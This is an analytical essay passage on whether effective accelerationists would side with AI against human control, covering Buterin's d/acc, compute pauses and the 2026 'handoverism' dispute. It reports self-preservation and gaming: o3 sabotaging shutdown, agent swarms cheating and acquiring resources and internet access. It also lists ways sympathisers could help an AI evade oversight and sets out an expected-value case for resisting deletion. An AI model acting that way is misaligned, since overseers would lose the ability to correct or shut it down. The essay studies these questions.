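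The risk of disaster accumulates with each new technology, but the total can stay small if each one makes the next less dangerous. If each new technology halved the risk from the next, starting at 1 percent, the total risk would never exceed 2 percent, however many were developed. Vitalik Buterin wants people to choose technologies with this in mind. He set out this approach, which he calls d/acc, short for "defensive acceleration", in his November 2023 essay "My techno-optimism".

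Buterin agrees with Verdon that technology has done enormous good and that delaying it is usually harmful. He also shares Verdon's fear of a world government that controls AI. But he thinks the direction of technological progress matters as well as its speed, and that AI differs from earlier inventions because it could produce minds that surpass human ones and leave no survivors to correct the mistake. He would accelerate technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as vaccines, better ventilation against airborne diseases, provably secure software, and tools that help people judge what they read without a central censor.

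Buterin does not want humans to live on as well-kept pets of a friendly superintelligence. He hopes that brain-computer interfaces, and perhaps later mind uploading, will let people keep pace with machines and go on making decisions that matter. Torres would presumably see this as another route to the end of the species, but Buterin thinks it would let people stay in charge of their own future and should be open to those who want it.

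Many defensive tools also help attackers. An AI that finds software flaws for engineers to repair will find the same flaws for a thief. Clean air and secure computers would remove some of the ways a hostile AI could hurt people, but they might not stop one that could outthink everyone and persuade people to help it.

In January 2025, Buterin considered what to do if superintelligence arrived before the defences were ready. He preferred to start with legal liability for the people who use, deploy and develop AI. He suggested that, if that was not enough, governments should be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. One way would be to build industrial AI chips that stopped working without weekly authorisation from three international bodies. That would require far more central control than Verdon is willing to accept.

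## Whether adherents would side with an AI against human control

Verdon would reject Vitalik Buterin's plan for cutting the world's computing power because he distrusts the people who would carry it out. Opposing this one form of human control doesn't mean he would side with an AI. A person can side with an AI by signing a petition or by committing a crime, and someone willing to do the first might be horrified by the second.

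### Degrees of siding with an AI

The mildest way to side with an AI against human control is to argue against limits on AI. Anyone may write, vote, lobby or sue to stop a rule they think is bad, and technology companies often do.

Refusing to enforce a limit goes further. A data centre manager might ignore an order to disconnect a system, or an engineer might notice a model copying files it shouldn't and decide not to report it.

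The most serious way to side with an AI is to help it resist the people responsible for it. A sympathiser could give it passwords, warn it about a planned shutdown, or hide a copy of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from its overseers.

People can do any of these things for reasons unrelated to the AI. The manager may only want to keep customers happy, and the engineer may fear losing their job. Someone sides with an AI in the full sense only if they want the AI to get its way.

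Lawfully publishing an AI model's weights can reduce human control more than most acts of defiance. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, anyone could download a copy. Each owner can switch off their own copy, but nobody, including DeepSeek, can switch off all of them. On Manifold, Verdon urged people who want a good future to contribute to open-source AI. He wants to spread control among many people and isn't acting for any AI, but no institution could recall a published model that turned out to be dangerous.

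Adherents who welcome machine successors and adherents who want AI to serve people have different reasons for choosing a side. The difference shows in four situations: a government orders a pause, an AI asks not to be shut down, one AI moves to seize power, and many AIs gradually push people out of the economy. Verdon's statements bear on all four, but any account of what he or other adherents would do is inference.

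### A government orders a pause

John Greer asked Verdon whether, if the United States paused work on the most advanced AI, he would want China to pause too. Verdon didn't say yes or no, but said the two countries would secretly break any deal they made because "there's too much upside". He also said he detests the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons, arguing that the weapons are purely destructive whereas intelligence creates order.

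Steve Hsu had argued earlier in the interview that a pause would need a world government, because a single country that kept building, such as Singapore, would win. Verdon agreed, and said anyone enforcing a pause would have to control "every ounce of compute" and every person trying to build a computer in a basement, and ban whole branches of knowledge.

Countries might cheat on a pause, as the Soviet Union did on the Biological Weapons Convention, which it signed in 1972 before secretly building the largest biological weapons programme in history. But the biggest AI data centres are harder to hide than a germ laboratory because they draw hundreds of megawatts, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Governments that agreed on a pause could begin by monitoring a few hundred buildings and a handful of factories.

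Enforcing a pause would get harder with time. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2024 that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need 12,500 after two years and about 24 after eight. A pause would presumably slow the research behind this trend, but Verdon's picture of officials searching basements is still much more plausible for a ten-year pause than for a two-year one.

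An adherent who wants AI to serve people would have to weigh the patients who would die during a two-year pause against the lives that extra caution might save. If the danger seemed large enough, they could support the pause without giving up any of their values. An adherent who hopes for machine successors might also support it, because two years is very short on the timescale they care about and researchers could use the time to learn whether machines can be conscious.

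So neither position on succession requires an adherent to oppose every pause. Verdon opposes them mainly because he distrusts central power and believes restrictions destroy variety. So far he has only argued against them. He predicted that "there's always gonna be a rebellious group somewhere", but he didn't tell anyone to join it. Someone who ran a forbidden model in a basement would be defying the government, but the model might still be doing exactly what its owner asked.

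### An AI asks not to be shut down

Verdon thinks people will soon seriously debate whether machines are conscious, especially as AI systems begin to persist over time. He told Hsu that this calls for a morality that doesn't depend on what a mind is made of. For the moment, he said, the machines have "little to no interest in self-persistence". He compared them to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes to himself. Someone starts the machine, it reads its notes and does a bit of work, and then someone shuts it down.

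In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, gave OpenAI's o3 model mathematics problems and warned it that the computer would shut down before the model had finished. The model sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When researchers told it to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100 runs.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) describes how swarms of AI agents at OpenAI worked together over the summer of 2026 to cheat on tasks, obtain resources and internet access, and "systematically investigate their own mortality". OpenAI began to disclose this at the end of July, after Verdon's interview. The agents also took self-sacrificial action, so a wish to survive can't have been all that drove them.

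None of this proves that the systems felt anything. o3 may have blocked the shutdown only because shutting down would have left the problems unfinished, and a model trained on human pleas for mercy can write a convincing one. An adherent who hears such a plea therefore has to decide how strongly it suggests that the system has feelings.

An adherent who wants AI to serve people would first consider what a system might do if left on when deciding whether to shut it down. They could still treat it kindly. If it can suffer, that is a reason to avoid hurting it, but people also restrain dangerous humans, who can suffer too.

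Adherents of the successor view value intelligence or consciousness in general, so the view gives only limited support to an individual AI. A company often shuts down a model to run a better one on the same chips, and the slogan "accelerate or die" applies to machines too. Verdon told Hsu that if immortality were best for evolution, people would already be immortal, and he told Greer that his own brain's program doesn't need to live forever. This suggests he should be just as relaxed about an old model's program. An adherent who refused to switch off an outdated AI would be acting from sympathy, which is a good human motive but doesn't follow from the thermodynamic argument.

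Verdon wants human culture to favour the persistence of machines as a class, and he warns that people who threaten to unplug machines or bomb their data centres will make enemies of them. Yudkowsky did write in *Time* in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, as a way to enforce an international ban.

The warning has some logic. Suppose an AI values continuing to run at 1 and deletion at 0. If people plan to delete it whatever it does, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of success gives it a reason to resist. If they promise instead to store it and perhaps run it again, and it values that at 0.5, resistance is worthwhile only if the chance of success is better than even. The promise works only on an AI that wants to survive and trusts the people making it, so an AI that mostly wants to finish some project would still resist.

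People can promise to preserve an AI model and still keep the ability to shut it down. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on an ordinary disk. Verdon regards Anthropic as the home of his opponents, but the company took a practical step toward the persistence of machines in November 2025, when it committed to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models for as long as it exists.

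Verdon never suggested in the interview that people should obey a machine that asks to stay on, and he said he was trying to avoid a war. Still, this is the situation in which his views could most easily lead someone to refuse to shut a machine down, rather than just argue against it. An engineer who believed that machines deserve to persist, and that threatening them is dangerous, might well hesitate to turn one off.

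### One AI moves to seize power

Verdon firmly opposes this. He told Hsu that effective altruists and doomers had produced Anthropic, that the company was "obsessed with singleton AI", and that it seemed close to creating a nefarious one, which the market did not want. His nightmare is a world government with a singleton. He said, "I would rather die than let that outcome happen," then added that he might move to Mars with Elon Musk instead.

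That remark is hard to reconcile with Verdon's official measure of good. A civilisation run by a singleton might last a very long time, and someone who cared only about persistence would have no reason to prefer death to living under one. Verdon evidently values freedom for its own sake.

He also objects to well-meaning singletons. He considers Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, a good person, but thinks that much power would attract people who are not, and that one of them could take over the company. He compared this to a "decapitation" attack, which a system with many centres could survive. He conceded that a central authority that banned every rival AI could, in principle, keep its own AI consistently moral, but he doesn't expect that to happen.

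An adherent who holds these beliefs, or one who cares only about human welfare, should want to stop an AI that was seizing power. But other parts of the creed could lead someone to the opposite conclusion. Verdon opposes a singleton partly because he thinks it would lack variety and adapt badly. An adherent who came to agree with roon, the OpenAI employee who argued with him that July, would no longer have that reason to oppose one. An adherent who admired intelligence above everything and thought this particular AI was a worthy heir might even be glad to help it.

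Verdon also advises people to tie themselves to whatever will thrive in the future. If one AI were clearly winning, a selfish person following that advice would join it. Verdon wouldn't draw this conclusion, but "accelerate or die" makes no exception for tyrants, so he would have to appeal to freedom or human welfare to reject it.

Adherents with good intentions might also act too late. Verdon says the greatest danger is a large gap in capability, and he wants to keep rivals close together. Acceleration and parity are both central to effective accelerationism, but faster progress makes parity harder to maintain unless followers also catch up faster. Suppose one company is eight months ahead of the next. If AI systems double in capability every year, the leader's systems are about 1.6 times as capable as its rival's. If they double every two months, the same lead makes them 16 times as capable.

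Once an AI had a lead like that, somebody would need the authority and the means to switch it off. Verdon told Greer that governments are the last institutions he wants in charge of AI, because bad governments, unlike bad companies, usually survive. He relies on other AI systems to contain a dangerous one, which could work while the others are nearly as capable. If it failed, he would want some institution to step in, but he has spent four years arguing against giving institutions that kind of power.

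### Many AIs displace people

If machines gradually replaced people at work, human control could shrink through ordinary purchases and investments, as companies found that decisions went faster without people involved. No AI would need to break a rule or ask anyone for help. An adherent could side with the machines just by voting against measures meant to protect people.

Whether adherents would side with an AI against human control depends on the policy in question. Suppose voters must decide whether to require a human doctor's approval for every prescription, and good evidence shows that AI systems make half as many mistakes as doctors. Anyone who cares about patients has reason to vote no, whatever they think about machines replacing humans. Now suppose the vote is on taxing companies run by machines to support people who can't find work. An adherent who wants AI to serve people should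 vote yes if the tax would work, but one who wants to maximise intelligence might see it as taking resources from better minds to keep worse ones comfortable.

In practice, many human-centred adherents might also vote no, because they expect the market to provide for people and would deny that the tax was necessary. Andreessen has promised that wages will keep rising. As long as these adherents believed that forecast, their position could have the same effect as the successor view. The two groups would differ in how they responded if wages fell for ten years.

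Verdon's main safeguard, variety among competing AI systems, would not keep humans in control. By his standards, a world with thousands of competing AI systems is healthy because it has variety and no single dominant power, even if people own little of it. The personal AI he wants everyone to own would help for a while, but he has already accepted machines that have no tie to humans.

He also wants to extend the US First Amendment's protection of free speech to "synthetic speech". He fears that whoever controls what AI systems may say will control what people think, and he accused Anthropic of quietly sabotaging its Fable model's answers about machine learning. The fear is reasonable, but strong protection for synthetic speech would also cover machines that campaigned against limits on machines, at a time when people might have little bargaining power left except their votes.

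An adherent with Verdon's beliefs seems more likely to end up on the machines' side in this situation than in the other three, because it requires no crime and there would be no single villain for him to oppose.

### What adherents have said and done

In December 2023 Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that, according to surveys, perhaps 15 percent of people willing to put e/acc in their Twitter profiles endorsed what he took to be Verdon's position, that an outcome likely to kill all humans would be fine. He cited the figure to be fair to the other 85 percent, most of whom he thought wanted people to survive but hadn't thought the matter through.

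This number is unreliable because Mowshowitz gave it in passing, without saying how many people had answered or how the question was worded. If 15 percent came from 20 answers, the true share could plausibly be between 3 and 38 percent. With 200 answers, the range would narrow to between 10 and 21 percent, but only if they came from a random sample of adherents. Twitter polls reach whoever follows the person asking, and in a movement fond of irony, some people will pick the most outrageous answer for fun.

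The question a survey asks also matters more than the percentage who agree. A person can think human extinction would be acceptable in the distant future and still report a misbehaving model now. To measure loyalty, a survey would have to describe a situation, such as a company ordering the shutdown of a model that has asked to stay on, and ask respondents whether they would protest, refuse or help the model escape.

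Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist and writer, describes San Francisco's AI circles in *Handing over humanity* (2026), three weeks after moving to the city. She overheard people say that it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better took their place, but successionism did not seem common to her. Adherents of e/acc are only some of the people in those circles.

Even an excellent survey might not predict behaviour. In the early 1930s the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a Chinese couple and visited 251 hotels and restaurants. Only one turned them away. When he later wrote to ask whether they would accept Chinese guests, more than 90 percent of those that replied said no. Adherents who post about welcoming our machine successors may likewise not act on what they say, and posting doesn't commit them to anything.

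Someone who has never thought about machine succession may still become attached to a particular AI. In June 2022, about a month after e/acc began, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine publicly claimed that the company's LaMDA chatbot was a person. He said it wanted researchers to ask for its consent before experimenting on it, and he introduced it to a lawyer. Google put him on leave and then dismissed him. In August 2025, OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model, and so many users protested that the company restored it for paying customers within days.

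Lemoine and the GPT-4o users took an AI's side against its maker, though only by arguing and complaining. They acted out of sympathy for a system they had talked to. The argument from thermodynamics appeals to admiration for growth, a much colder feeling that may be less likely to make anyone risk prison for a particular machine.

Verdon acts as though he expects people and their institutions to stay in charge for some time. He told Greer that he posted to shift public opinion and so prevent heavy regulation of AI, and that "we won", at least for now. He describes himself as aligned with the Trump administration's AI policy, and he is working towards American citizenship. He builds chips, and his company has signed a letter of intent that would make the US government a shareholder.

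His commercial interest also gives him a reason to oppose government limits on AI, since a hardware company gains when there are fewer of them. But its customers want machines that do what they are told. An AI that resisted its owners would be a defective product, and a company that had helped it could expect lawsuits. If e/acc is mainly a justification for seeking profit, that makes opposing limits on AI more likely and helping an AI resist its owners less likely.

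However, the movement is too loose for anyone to vouch for all its adherents. If one in a thousand meant every word, nobody could expel or even identify that person. What that person could do would depend on their job, since an engineer with access to a model's weights might be able to free it from a laboratory, while enthusiasts with only Twitter accounts could not. Companies guard against this as they do against spies and thieves, by limiting what any single employee can copy, and these limits work regardless of what the employee believes.

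### The dispute over handing control to AI

The fiercest argument in late 2026 about giving machines control was over "handoverism", the view that humanity should hand control of its future to AI. The argument hardly concerned e/acc, and most of the people accused of holding this view belong to the AI safety circles that e/acc was founded to mock.

Scott Alexander had distinguished handoverism from successionism that October. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Alexander defines successionism as the view that AI should rule the Earth even if it overrides human interests, and says almost everyone in AI safety opposes it. Handoverists put human interests first, but they think properly aligned AIs might serve those interests best from positions of control. Alexander finds this plausible. Teslo believes he favours a version in which people who were satisfied that a godlike AI was fully aligned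 would ask it to arrange the world as it saw fit.

Teslo asks how anyone could ever establish that, and what role the consent of most of humanity would play. Consent matters to what counts as siding with an AI. People who voted for a handover they could reverse would be using human control. But if the staff of one company made a permanent handover for everyone, they would be siding with an AI against the control of nearly all other humans, even if the AI was kind.

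She estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community outside the laboratories holds some version of the view, and a higher share of people in core roles inside them. This is an informed guess from several weeks of conversations, and she did not draw a sample. Her estimate includes people who regret the outcome they expect. An employee of a large AI company told her that a world ruled by a hopefully benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but he saw no other option once superintelligence existed.

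Others stated the estimate more firmly when they repeated it. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo as finding that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community "supports" handover, but being resigned to handover is not the same as supporting it.

The dispute reached the wider public on 25 November, when Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees had formed a consensus that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. She cited people familiar with internal discussions and listed remarks by Amodei, including one from February that people would "really want to turn it over" to AI in life-critical cases. Supporters of this view compare it to self-driving cars, saying that people should drive much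 less once the cars are demonstrably safer than human drivers.

Amodei answered the same day. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei called it absurd to suggest he wanted to "surrender human free will" and said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He added that neither efficiency nor security would justify giving up legitimacy or people's right to govern themselves.

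His denial is compatible with the remarks that Mills collected, because people can give machines many tasks and still keep the final say. A passenger in a self-driving car can still choose the destination, and a legislature can still ban the car. Mills also quotes Amodei as wanting people to stay in charge in many cases, even if they make worse decisions. The distinction could become unclear if machines performed so many tasks that nobody could take them back, but a person can worry about that without having planned it.

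Williams doubts the denial, arguing that one can reasonably infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. One example may be co-founder Tom Brown, who, according to Parekh, spoke of a "handoff" in a 2025 interview. Williams made a similar charge against effective altruism as a whole in an earlier article, *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (2026).

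Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, believes Amodei's denial and finds it consistent with everything else Amodei has said in public. The most embarrassing evidence against it is an Anthropic slide describing a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mowshowitz traces the slide to a 2023 presentation and doubts that the company fully approved it. He also suspects that the "top AI executives" criticising Anthropic mostly speak for OpenAI, its main competitor.

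Mowshowitz thinks most AI companies know that people don't want a handover, but he has seen no plan for superintelligence that avoids one without ending in something worse. The only alternative he knows of is not to build it. If he is right, a company could sincerely reject handoverism and still bring about a handover. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Roon wrote that opposing a handoff in principle is easy, but that organisations that commit themselves to the machine future have succeeded and so keep committing more to it.

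This is close to "accelerate or die", though roon offers it as an observation. It suggests that how much control people keep may depend less on who believes in machine succession than on how strongly companies are rewarded for removing people from decision-making.

If effective accelerationism and handoverism are mistakes, they are nearly opposite ones. A handoverist puts human interests first and would let a single AI take charge if it was good to people. Verdon would fight that AI, but he would let many competing machines take over the economy whether or not people benefited. A handoverist would want someone to intervene in that case.
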